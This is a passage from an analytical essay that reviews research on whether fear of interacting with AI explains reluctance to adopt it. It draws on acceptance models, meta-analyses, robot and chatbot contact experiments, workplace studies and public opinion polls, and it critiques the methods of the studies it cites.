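Fred Davis introduced the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) in 1986. In this model, people's beliefs about a technology shape their attitude toward it, their attitude shapes their intention to use it, and their intention leads to use. The two central beliefs are perceived usefulness, or how much a person expects the technology to help, and perceived ease of use. The original model did not include anxiety. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) traces how later versions added more influences, including computer anxiety in TAM3 (2008). In TAM3, anxiety matters because it makes a system seem harder to use.

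The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, merged eight earlier models. It has four main predictors:

- Performance expectancy is the belief that the technology will improve one's work, much like perceived usefulness.
- Effort expectancy is the belief that it will be easy to use.
- Social influence is the belief that colleagues, managers or other important people think one should use it.
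- Facilitating conditions are the training, equipment and support that people believe they have.

In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence predict people's intention to use a technology, and facilitating conditions predict use. In the original research by Venkatesh's group, UTAUT explained up to 70 percent of the variation in intentions without including anxiety. According to Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, the group left anxiety out because its effects had been inconsistent across studies. Wolfe and colleagues put it back for AI, arguing that fears about jobs, professional control and algorithmic errors influence people regardless of how useful they think a system is. However, those fears are mostly about the consequences of AI rather than about interacting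 with it.

In these models, anxiety can affect the intention to use a tool in several ways. It might reduce intention directly, so that a nervous accountant avoids a tool she considers excellent. It might change her beliefs, leading her to underrate the tool or think it is hard to use. Or it might weaken the influence of those beliefs on her intention. *Generative artificial intelligence acceptance, anxiety, and behavioral intention in the middle east*, a study of nursing students, starts from the third hypothesis, that usefulness counts for less among anxious students.

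AGAWA cannot distinguish these possibilities because it combines usefulness and attitude in one score. Studies that measure usefulness, anxiety and intention separately are better suited to the question.

### Anxiety compared with usefulness

#### Clinicians

The most relevant pooled evidence comes from health care. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of health workers and medical students, covering AI systems that advise on diagnosis or treatment. One statement from the anxiety questionnaires, "I feel apprehensive about using the system", is close to fear of interaction and does not mention jobs or society.

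The table shows how the main predictors correlate with intention to use such systems, after correction for measurement error.

| Predictor | Samples | People | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 1,840 | 0.73 |
| Performance expectancy | 16 | 3,295 | 0.66 |
| Social influence | 15 | 3,058 | 0.66 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 1,048 | 0.66 |
| Effort expectancy | 15 | 3,058 | 0.55 |
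| Anxiety | 3 | 391 | −0.41 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | 2,428 | −0.21 |

Anxiety has a moderate correlation with intention (−0.41), but only three samples measured it, and their results varied widely. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.98 to 0.15, so Dingel and colleagues could not conclude that the two are related. Their table gives the upper limit as −0.15, which would exclude zero, but this must be a misprint because the interval should extend about equally far on both sides of −0.41. Their abstract nevertheless lists anxiety among the relevant predictors, so a reader who saw only the abstract and the table would be too confident that anxiety is related to intention.

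Dingel and colleagues also fitted a model that included anxiety, trust and the four UTAUT predictors. With the other predictors held constant, anxiety had a coefficient of −0.20, compared with 0.23 for performance expectancy, 0.31 for facilitating conditions and 0.38 for trust. Anxiety accounted for about 10 percent of the variation the model explained, and performance expectancy for about 19 percent.

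This is the best available sign that anxiety still matters after accounting for usefulness, but it is shaky. The reported *p*-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if about 850 people had answered everything, but only 391 contributed to the correlation between anxiety and intention. The model also gives ease of use a negative coefficient (−0.11), which would mean that clinicians prefer systems that are harder to use. Odd results like this are common when predictors overlap heavily and their correlations come from different groups of people, and the same problem could distort the coefficient for anxiety.

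Even a reliable coefficient would need careful interpretation. If anxiety and usefulness correlated at −0.4 among clinicians, and their correlations with intention were as in the table, holding usefulness constant would shrink anxiety's coefficient from −0.41 to about −0.17. The difference of −0.24 is the part that anxiety shares with low expectations of usefulness. If anxiety makes clinicians underrate AI, that part belongs to the effect of anxiety, and −0.17 is an underestimate. If clinicians are anxious because they have seen AI give useless advice, that part should not be counted as an effect of anxiety. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using surveys that measure everything on one day.

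#### Students

There are many more studies of students, but they hardly help because few measure anxiety. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pooled 27 studies and examined nine predictors, none of which was anxiety. Attitude had an effect of 0.58 on intention, and usefulness had an effect of 0.39. Santini and colleagues combined 30 studies of ChatGPT with over 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. They consider AI anxiety a promising addition to the technology acceptance model (TAM), but they left it out because too few of the studies had measured it.

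This gap exists partly because researchers who use TAM or UTAUT measure the predictors in those models, so there is rarely enough data on other factors for a meta-analysis. The lack of a pooled effect for anxiety among students is therefore not evidence that the effect is zero.

The effect of usefulness is better documented than that of anxiety, though it varies. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) drew on 119 studies from 2026 and found that usefulness had an average effect on intention of 0.33, while ease of use and social influence each had an average effect of 0.21. In Chinese samples, usefulness had a smaller effect than elsewhere (0.27 against 0.37) and social influence had a larger one (0.25 against 0.17). For four of the six relationships it examined, a new study could plausibly find no effect. If the effects of well-studied predictors vary this much, three samples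 of clinicians are a weak basis for a general estimate of anxiety's effect.

Worries about risk seem to predict willingness to use AI even less consistently. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, a study of first-year students, ease of use was linked to intention to use AI through usefulness, but neither of two kinds of risk concern had a stable relationship with intention. The results changed with the method of analysis.

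In contrast to the Polish result, Sivenas found that Greek pupils' anxiety was unrelated to their attitudes toward AI. Pupils who had used ChatGPT before had better attitudes but were not reliably less anxious. Age and country may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but so may the questionnaires. The pupils answered the AI Anxiety Scale, while the Polish students answered a version of the NARS, which measures attitudes. Two measures of attitude should agree better than a measure of anxiety and a measure of attitude.

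#### AI in place of a person

Much research on acceptance compares AI with a human who could do the same task. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people. They found that people were only slightly reluctant to accept AI instead of a human, and that this reluctance was decreasing. The AI's capability, role, range of expertise and resemblance to a human all influenced acceptance.

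Fear as a personal trait cannot easily explain why the same person is more willing to accept a capable system than a poor one. An office worker who is nervous about AI may let it check her spelling but not write to her clients. Trust may be part of the explanation. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that usefulness influenced acceptance through trust and attitudes.

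Li and colleagues count both attitudes and behaviour as acceptance, and they define the attitude to include feeling comfortable relying on AI instead of a person. A fear scale would correlate with acceptance in this sense partly because both measures include how comfortable people feel.

### Employees at a consulting firm

Unlike students, who predict how they will work, employees can report what they do. Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm, of whom 1,256 used AI tools in their work and 1,001 did not. The survey covered anxiety, usefulness, intention and the other parts of the extended UTAUT.

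However, only people who already used AI answered these questions, because the researchers reasoned that non-users lacked the experience to judge AI's benefits or the effort it takes. Excluding non-users is sensible for questions about ease of use but a serious loss for questions about anxiety, since people who avoid AI out of fear would be among the 1,001 excluded.

Among users, anxiety correlated negatively with most other parts of the model. Usefulness correlated at 0.64 with attitude toward AI but only at 0.30 with intention to use it, a much weaker correlation than among clinicians. One reason is that the intention questions were not very reliable (alpha 0.63). Another may be that most of these people already used AI at least several times a week, so their intentions varied little.

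Anxiety also differed by employees' experience and level in the firm, though each accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation. Wolfe and colleagues did not test which groups were more anxious. They see the repeated differences as a sign that anxiety is central to accepting AI, but differences in anxiety between groups don't show that anxiety affects what people do. The same groups used AI about equally often. This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because with such small differences in anxiety, even a moderate link between anxiety and use would produce differences in use too small to notice.

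Seventy percent of directors used AI, compared with 50 percent of consultants. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that senior staff have more opportunity, freedom and incentive to use it. People who do not fear AI may still look reluctant in a usage report because they lack a software licence or permission to enter client data.

### From willingness to use

Sikorski and colleagues measured use with one question about how often students used generative AI tools. The answers ranged from "never" to "almost every day or every day". They call this a measure of willingness, but it measures reported behaviour.

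The correlation between attitude and frequency of use is 0.568 in the paper's text but −0.568 in its table. A negative correlation would mean that students who approved of AI used it less. The positive figure is almost certainly right because the researchers predicted a positive correlation and report that the result confirmed their prediction.

The researchers do not report how fear of interaction correlates with use of AI. If fear affected use only through attitude, as their model suggests, the correlation would be −0.562 × 0.568, or −0.32, and fear would account for about 10 percent of the variation in use. But the two published correlations are compatible with any value from almost −1 to +0.36, so fearful students might even use AI slightly more than others. The researchers have published their data, so this would be easy to check.

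Other research generally finds that people who intend to use AI do use it, with some disagreement about how closely the two are related:

| Source | People | Intention and use |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and colleagues | Clinicians, three samples | 0.85 |
| *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* | Students, pooled surveys | 0.52 |

*A two-step structural equation modeling and explainable machine learning framework* reports a much higher figure for students, 0.82. Figures this high probably exaggerate how well intentions predict behaviour. When people report their intentions and their current use in the same survey, those who already use AI every day will naturally say they intend to use it. A better test would record people's intentions first and check the software's logs a few months later.

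A meta-analysis of 440 results on resistance to AI, described on the website *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, found smaller effects in more realistic studies. Only 67 of the results came from measures of behaviour. People's answers about imagined situations may therefore overstate how much they resist AI when they have a task to finish.

Fear may also affect people in ways that usage figures don't measure. If a manager requires everyone to use an AI assistant, frightened and relaxed employees may open it equally often. But the frightened ones might keep their requests short, avoid its voice function, or leave work more tired. Their fear would then harm them, and perhaps the quality of their work, without reducing adoption.

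The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. Polish students with higher interaction scores clearly had a less favourable view of AI at work, even if dislike explains some of the relationship. Among clinicians, anxiety may reduce the intention to use AI even after accounting for low expectations of its usefulness, but trust and usefulness predict that intention better. The studies offer mostly indirect estimates for actual use, and these correlations cannot show that fear is the cause.

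## Does fear cause reluctance, and can it be reduced?

Polish students who scored higher on fear of interaction tended to have a less favourable attitude toward AI at work (*r* = −0.56). Sikorski and colleagues treat this fear as a possible obstacle to bringing AI into the workplace. But the correlation could have come about in several ways, so it doesn't show that reducing fear would increase use.

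### Four explanations

Suppose the translator's brother, who gets flustered when a machine answers him aloud, scores high on fear and low on willingness to work with AI. There are four possible explanations:

- Fear reduces use. He avoids AI because dealing with it makes him nervous.
- Lack of use keeps the fear alive. His job has never required AI, so he has never found out that he would get used to it.
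- Something else causes both. He may have little confidence with technology, which makes him nervous around new devices and also makes him expect little benefit from them.
- The questionnaires overlap. He may simply dislike AI, and express the same dislike when he rates his unease about a job with AI and when he rates AI as a help at work.

More than one of these can be true of the same person. Fear and avoidance can also reinforce each other, much as someone who avoids dogs never learns that most don't bite.

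General anxiety is unlikely to be a common cause of fear and reluctance. Among Japanese students, trait anxiety correlated at only 0.26 with the interaction subscale, so even if it predicted willingness perfectly, it could not produce a correlation between fear and willingness larger than 0.26. A trait would need to correlate at about 0.75 with both to produce a correlation of 0.56 on its own. Low confidence with technology is a better candidate because it is closer to the content of both questionnaires.

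Different kinds of study are needed to test each explanation:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear reduces use | Reduce fear in a random half of a group, then record how much everyone uses AI | The half with less fear uses AI more |
| Lack of use keeps fear alive | Give a random half regular contact with AI | Fear falls more in that half |
| Something else causes both | Survey the same people repeatedly | Fearful people use AI less, but a person's use doesn't rise when their fear falls |
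| The questionnaires overlap | Compare fear scores with software logs instead of another questionnaire | The correlation becomes much smaller |

Reducing fear without changing anything else is difficult. A course might make a nurse less anxious, teach her to use the software and convince her that it saves time. If she then used it more, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers could isolate the effect of reduced anxiety by comparing two courses that teach the same skills, only one of which also addresses anxiety.

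### Experiments with contact

Most of the relevant experiments give people contact with a machine and measure how their attitudes change. They therefore test whether lack of use sustains fear, but not whether fear makes people reluctant to use machines.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to meet a robot may already like robots. A review by Savela and colleagues found that studies with real robots reported positive attitudes more often than studies with imagined ones, according to *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023). The difference could come from contact or from who volunteers.

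#### Five minutes with Pepper

Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) avoided this problem in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*. They recruited 40 pairs of people who knew each other well, mostly students and staff at an English university. Everyone filled in the NARS online. At the laboratory, the researchers randomly assigned the pairs to robot or control conditions. In the robot condition, one person spent up to five minutes with Pepper, a 120-centimetre-tall humanoid robot that recommended shampoo. That person then recorded a video about the meeting for their friend to watch. The table shows the average NARS score per statement, from 1 to 5.

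| Group of 20 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met Pepper | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Watched a friend's video about Pepper | 2.75 | 2.74 |
| Watched a friend's video about a person | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| Neither met a robot nor watched a video | 2.80 | 2.79 |

NARS scores changed significantly only among the people who met Pepper. After a five-minute conversation about hair, their scores fell by 0.34 per statement, or nearly five points on the total, which ranges from 14 to 70. This is a moderate effect, about half the standard deviation of their scores before the meeting. Hearing about the robot from a friend did not significantly change scores.

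However, the researchers measured the change immediately afterwards, so it may not have lasted. Participants may also have answered politely, since they could guess that a robotics centre would want them to like its robot. On an association test, where politeness should matter less, people who met Pepper still became less negative, and their score fell from 0.50 to 0.31. But the score of those who watched a video about a person also fell, from 0.44 to 0.34, so practice at the test may explain some of the change. Because Sarda Gou and colleagues used a single NARS total, their result could reflect less fear, less dislike or fewer worries about society.

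Ratings of individual statements suggest that contact with robots can reduce unease where it already exists. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, 47 teenagers rated ten NARS statements before and after they operated, used and watched robots. Their unease about talking to robots fell by 0.47 points, about half the standard deviation of the changes. Their ratings for nervousness in front of a robot stayed the same, because most had strongly disagreed with that statement from the start. It is hard to tell from before-and-after scores alone how much of the improvement came from the robots and how much from an enjoyable day.

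#### A first conversation with a chatbot

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an experiment in April 2023, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 220 people, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot, made them enjoy it more, and gave them a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do.

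People became less afraid of AI in some familiar, concrete uses, such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. This fits the distinction between fear of interaction and societal worry, since people learn from a pleasant chat how chatting with AI feels but learn little about AI in government.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which either an algorithm or a human assigned tasks to more than 1,500 American online workers. Having an algorithm as a boss affected how they worked but not whether they supported AI in public policy. Reading experts' comments about AI's benefits or harms did change their support, and the change was still there days later. Yotam Margalit, one of the researchers, argues that people are open to learning about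 AI and revising their views.

Trying a tool can improve people's opinion of it without removing their wish for protection from its effects. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) studied 1,041 British adults of working age and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about it and did not feel more at risk from it, but they supported progressive social policy more than those who had not used it.

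#### Longer use

There is much less evidence on whether fear stays lower after repeated use. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on each of five days, and kept a journal on five other days. Their general attitudes toward AI were no better after the week of chatting than after the week of journaling.

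This result may underestimate the effect of contact. The students answered the questionnaire only at the end of each week, and 27 of them chatted first. If ChatGPT had permanently improved those students' attitudes, they would still have been more positive after the journaling week, and comparing the two weeks would not have shown the improvement. A questionnaire before the first week would have solved this problem. Most of the students had probably also used a chatbot before the study, so five more days may have taught them little.

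Larger and longer chatbot studies have mostly addressed other questions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to different tasks and versions of the chatbot, and measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fear of AI was not among the main outcomes, and the study had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot. A similar study with such a group, a few questions about nervousness and a follow-up after six months would fill most of this gap.

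### Contact at work

Studies of workplaces last longer than laboratory experiments, but researchers can rarely decide at random who gets a robot.

#### A robot in the canteen

*Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025) came close to an experiment. An organisation with 110 employees put a Pepper robot in the largest of its three canteen sites for six weeks. Each morning it stood by the time clock, greeted the staff and asked how they had slept. Later it told jokes in the break room and explained the menu to guests. Staff at the other two sites had no contact with it.

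Afterwards, 31 employees ranked pictures of ten robots, including Pepper, with 10 as the best rank. Pepper's average overall rank was 8.3 among the 14 who had interacted with it and 6.6 among the 17 who had not. For wanting the robot at work, the averages were 7.6 and 6.3, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.054). Nobody ranked the robots before Pepper arrived, so the sites may already have differed. Less than a third of the staff took part, and those who had enjoyed the robot may have been keener to talk about it.

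The interviews show that people can like a robot without wanting to work with it. One man said Pepper was interesting at first but he soon lost interest. He ranked it second overall, but third from last as a robot to have at work.

#### Robots in Finnish home care

The longest study with the NARS had less encouraging results. *Impacts of a Care Robotics Project on Finnish Home Care Workers’ Attitudes* surveyed the home care workers of one small municipality in 2016 and again in late 2019. Between the surveys, a care robotics project held four workshops with robots and put the robot Pepper in a housing unit with ten elderly residents for five weeks. The study compared 35 workers in the first survey and 34 in the second with care workers elsewhere in Finland. The table shows average scores from 1 to 5. Higher scores on the three NARS subscales mean more negative attitudes.

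| Measure | Project, 2016 | Project, 2019 | Elsewhere, 2016 | Elsewhere, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 2.56 | 2.52 | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| Social influence | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Emotion | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| Robots useful in practical care | 2.77 | 2.97 | 2.54 | 2.51 |
| Robots useful for safety | 3.35 | 3.75 | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Robots useful for guidance and reminders | 3.97 | 4.25 | 3.73 | 3.81 |

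Interaction scores hardly changed. Scores on the other two subscales became slightly more negative among the project's workers, but not significantly. This surprised the researchers, who had expected meeting robots to reduce fear. They suggest that care workers build their professional identity around personal contact with the people they look after, and may fear that robots would replace that contact.

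In 2019 the project's workers rated robots as significantly more useful in practical care and for guidance than workers elsewhere did, and the researchers count this as support for the project. But the project's workers had already given higher ratings on both in 2016, so the test is whether the gap grew. It grew from 0.24 to 0.46 points for practical care and from 0.24 to 0.44 for guidance. Neither increase is close to statistical significance, based on a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

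The study is also too small to establish that contact doesn't reduce fear. The 95 percent interval for the project's effect on interaction scores runs from a fall of 0.47 points to a rise of 0.42. The study could have missed a drop of half a standard deviation in these scores, as large as the drop Pepper produced in total scores in England. Only 12 to 16 percent of the care workers elsewhere answered, and the researchers could not check whether the same people answered both times.

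Many workers may also have had very little contact with robots. Thirty-five attended the first robotics workshop, but only nine, two and four attended the next three. The final survey took place about a year after Pepper's five-week stay, so any improvement may have faded by then.

#### The same workers over time

Repeated surveys can separate the effect of contact with robots from differences between people who have that contact and people who don't. Researchers in Finland surveyed 830 workers four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. They asked how comfortable the workers would feel using a robot as equipment and having one as a colleague, then added the two answers to get a score from 2 to 14.

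Workers with experience of robots scored 1.33 points higher on comfort with robots than similar workers without experience. When the same person first gained experience, their score rose by only 0.32 points, about a quarter as much. This suggests that most of the gap between workers reflects who comes into contact with robots. People who became more confident that they could use robots also became more comfortable with them, as one would expect if confidence increased both contact and comfort. The survey measured comfort rather than fear, and it ended before generative AI became common at work.

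Long experience with AI may reduce some worries and increase others. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 558 people, those who had used AI for six years or more were less technophobic than those who had used it for a year or less, but more afraid of AI rebelling against human control. People with four or five years of experience worried more about jobs than newcomers did. Experienced users may have learned to take these risks more seriously, or early users may have been people who followed AI closely, and one survey is not enough to tell which.

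### Why contact helps and when it backfires

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups of people reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Sarda Gou and colleagues extend this idea to robots. Contact may help in at least three ways: robots become familiar, people learn how to use them, and people find out what robots can and cannot do.

Many people's expectations of robots come from films. In *Great Expectations?*, people who remembered more threatening fictional robots were more likely to expect real robots to become dangerous, while people who had met a real robot worried less about this. A few minutes with a shop robot may be enough to correct these expectations. People with little experience also have the most to learn. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 12 of 22 software developers said that using AI more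 during the study had affected their view of it, and these 12 had used it less beforehand than the others.

Correcting people's expectations of robots can also mean lowering them. González, Geiskkovitch and Young (2023), in *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, left a small humanoid robot in the homes of 14 older adults for 48 hours. It asked general questions such as "What has been on your mind lately?", waited for the person to finish talking and then asked another, without recognising any of the words. Everyone managed to use it, and nobody reported a fault. Their anxiety about robots fell, but their attitude, trust and intention to use such robots got worse. They seem to have found that the robot was harmless but that they didn't particularly want one. This is a clear example of fear falling without willingness rising, although with 14 people and no comparison group it is only suggestive.

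Novelty can also wear off with chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they felt less drawn to the chatbot and told it less about themselves. Measuring attitudes only after the first conversation would have given too favourable a picture.

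Some robots are also more sociable than their users want. According to Schönmann and colleagues, older people often reject robots whose main purpose is social interaction, but are more open to ones that fetch things or call for help. More contact may do little to change this, because they object to the robot's purpose. In the Finnish project, Pepper hosted bingo and exercise sessions, which may have confirmed care workers' suspicion that robots were meant to do the human part of their job.

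A pleasant encounter with a robot may not improve every attitude toward robots. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid robot guided older people as they walked. When it guided them without touch, they averaged 1.04 for negative emotions, close to the lowest possible score. Yet their NARS scores tended to rise slightly after the experiment, mainly on the social influence subscale. Perhaps seeing a capable robot made it easier to imagine how robots could affect society.

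Forced use could worsen fear by taking away people's sense of control, but there is little evidence on this. Every employee at the canteen site had to clock in next to Pepper, and those who interacted with it still rated it higher. But they could walk on after a greeting, unlike an employee whose work stops whenever an AI system fails.

Methods other than contact can also backfire. *Diversity Training With Robots* tested two techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice between people. Asking participants to suppress stereotypes reduced negative attitudes toward robots, but asking them to take a robot's perspective backfired.

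### Should employers try to reduce fear?

There is a fairly strong case for trying to reduce fear where people really are nervous, because fear is unpleasant and a short, well-run introduction is inexpensive. Fear may also affect what people do even when they say they are willing. In *Predictors of High School Students' Intentions and Behaviors in Using AI*, anxiety did not predict students' intention to use AI for learning, but anxious students were less likely to ask it for help and, especially, to apply its answers (a coefficient of −0.25). If anxiety causes this difference, asking people about their intentions would miss most of the harm. However, students who rarely use AI may also stay anxious because they get little practice.

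Much of the practical advice assumes that training reduces fear. *Analysis of latent profiles and influencing factors of artificial intelligence anxiety*, a study of newly recruited nurses, found that those with AI training were more likely to combine low anxiety with high acceptance, and it recommends training as a key way to relieve anxiety. But the nurses were surveyed only once, so the study can't show that training reduced their anxiety. Hospitals may train the nurses who are already interested. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a similar correlation but says that better knowledge of AI will not necessarily reduce anxiety, and calls for intervention studies.

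The study of new nurses also describes the belief that AI will replace nurses as a misconception that training should correct. But that belief is a prediction about hospitals and their budgets. A nurse can hold it without fear, and she might be right about some of her tasks. Learning to operate the software would give her little reason to change her mind.

Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, found that Finnish workers' fears of being replaced by technology stayed stable between 2018 and 2023 and did not predict what later happened to those workers in the labour market. But the data end just as generative AI was reaching workplaces. Workers who expect trouble may also retrain in time to avoid it, which would make a justified fear look mistaken.

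Reluctance can also come from a sound judgement about a system's faults. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports that practitioners and researchers saw little evidence that AI performs well enough for consistent, secure public services. They note that a wrongful denial of benefits can be a matter of life and death. An official who has seen such errors has good reason to resist using the system, even if using it doesn't make her anxious.

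The NARS cannot distinguish this official from a frightened colleague. Suppose both answer a version about AI. The official strongly agrees that she would be uneasy in a job that required AI and that she hates the idea of AI making judgements. Her colleague strongly agrees that he would be nervous using AI in front of others and would feel paranoid talking with it. If each strongly disagrees with the other four interaction statements, both score 14.

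They need different things from their employer. The colleague might benefit from an hour of practice with nobody watching. The official needs to know how often the system is wrong and have the authority to overrule it. If a course made her more comfortable with the system but its accuracy didn't improve, she might let more wrongful denials through, and the employer would record this in its figures as successful adoption.

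A better aim is for people to use AI for tasks it does well and refuse it for others. After a short conversation with a chatbot, participants in Schmidt and colleagues' study became less afraid of it and more critical of its abilities. An employer could test whether staff use AI appropriately by giving them a mixture of correct and faulty AI answers and checking which ones they accept.

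## What public opinion surveys show

The argument's fifth premise is that fear of interaction accounts for the public's reluctance about AI. Testing this requires surveys of whole populations, but the big pollsters don't use the NARS. They ask about nervousness, comfort, concern, use, and the pace of development. An unfavourable answer to any of these is easy to mistake for fear.

The translator who chats with AI all day and her brother who hands the phone to someone else might answer like this:

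| Question, in short | Translator | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI products make you nervous? | Yes, when she thinks of children using them | Yes |
| Would you be comfortable with a machine helping you at work? | Yes | No |
| Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | Concerned | Excited |
| Is AI developing too fast? | Yes | No |
| Do you use AI at work? | Every day | When he has to |

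The comfort question is the only one where his answer shows his unease and hers doesn't look like fear. His answers about concern and pace would place him among the public's enthusiasts.

### Nervousness and comfort

Ipsos, an international polling company, asks people every year whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. In the 2026 survey, an average of 50 percent across 32 countries said yes, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Among large international polls, this one comes fairly close to measuring fear of interaction, because nervousness is a feeling and people deal with products directly. But respondents don't have to say what makes them nervous, which could be talking to a chatbot or what the company does with the conversation.

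People who are nervous about AI may also like it. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in 2025, an average of 53 percent of people across 30 countries were nervous about AI products and 52 percent were excited about them. These add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent must have been both, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

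The trend is less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI from Stanford University, reports nervousness in the same 2025 survey as 52 percent, two points higher than the year before, and notes that Ipsos has changed its set of countries over time. The drop to 50 percent in 2026 could therefore be partly due to new countries. If Ipsos kept the same 30 countries and added two, those two would account for the whole drop only if about 5 percent of their people were nervous, starting from 53 percent in 2025, or about 20 percent, starting from 52. Those rates would be remarkably low, so nervousness may really have fallen slightly, unless Ipsos also replaced some of the other countries.

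In 2012, 2014 and 2017, the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys asked Europeans how comfortable they would feel with, for example, a robot assisting them at work or performing a medical operation on them. These questions measure fear of interaction more closely than the Ipsos question does, because respondents have to imagine a particular encounter. But they don't measure fear alone, since someone who isn't afraid of robots might still refuse robotic surgery because she thinks a human surgeon would do it better.

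The Eurobarometer results also show that opinions of robots depend heavily on what the robots are for. In 2012, 70 percent of Europeans had a positive view of robots in general, yet 60 percent wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, so at least 30 percent held both views. Positive views fell to 64 percent in 2014 and 61 percent in 2017, but the 2017 question also covered AI, so only the 2012 and 2014 figures are directly comparable. A 2024 Eurobarometer survey about work found that just over 60 percent viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and 84 percent thought AI there needed careful management.

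### Concern and the pace of development

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, has the best long-running American survey question on AI. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) has kept the answer options the same, apart from small changes for phone respondents. The table, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, shows the percentages. In the newest wave, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

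| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made chatbots famous. Since then the figure has moved by no more than two points, about what one would expect from sampling error.

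The question measures worry about AI's effect on society more than fear of interacting with it. It is about the spread of AI, so someone who has never used a chatbot may answer with a child's homework or job in mind. It also compares concern with excitement, so the "more concerned" share can grow without anybody becoming more worried, if excited people lose their enthusiasm. The share who were more excited than concerned has halved since 2021, which may explain some of the change.

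In 2021, Pew found that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern about AI. In June 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. This is a prediction about the economy, and people can make it without feeling afraid.

Questions about the pace of AI are even less related to fear of interaction. In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll came from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

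People who are entirely at ease with AI can still think it is moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, point out that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which could happen without his ever interacting with one.

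Political loyalty also seems to affect the answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap in a poll from 29 May to 1 June, when 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The polls differ in wording and method, so the gap may not have widened. But President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down, and his supporters may have adopted his view. Nervousness about talking to a chatbot would probably not depend on party in this way.

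Polls don't yet show a reliable trend in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Pew found 63 percent saying "too quickly" in February 2026, and YouGov found 71 percent in early May. Pew's respondents could choose "not sure", and 16 percent did. The February and September figures come from different series and shouldn't be compared directly, but all the polls found a clear majority who thought AI was moving too fast.

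### Use at work

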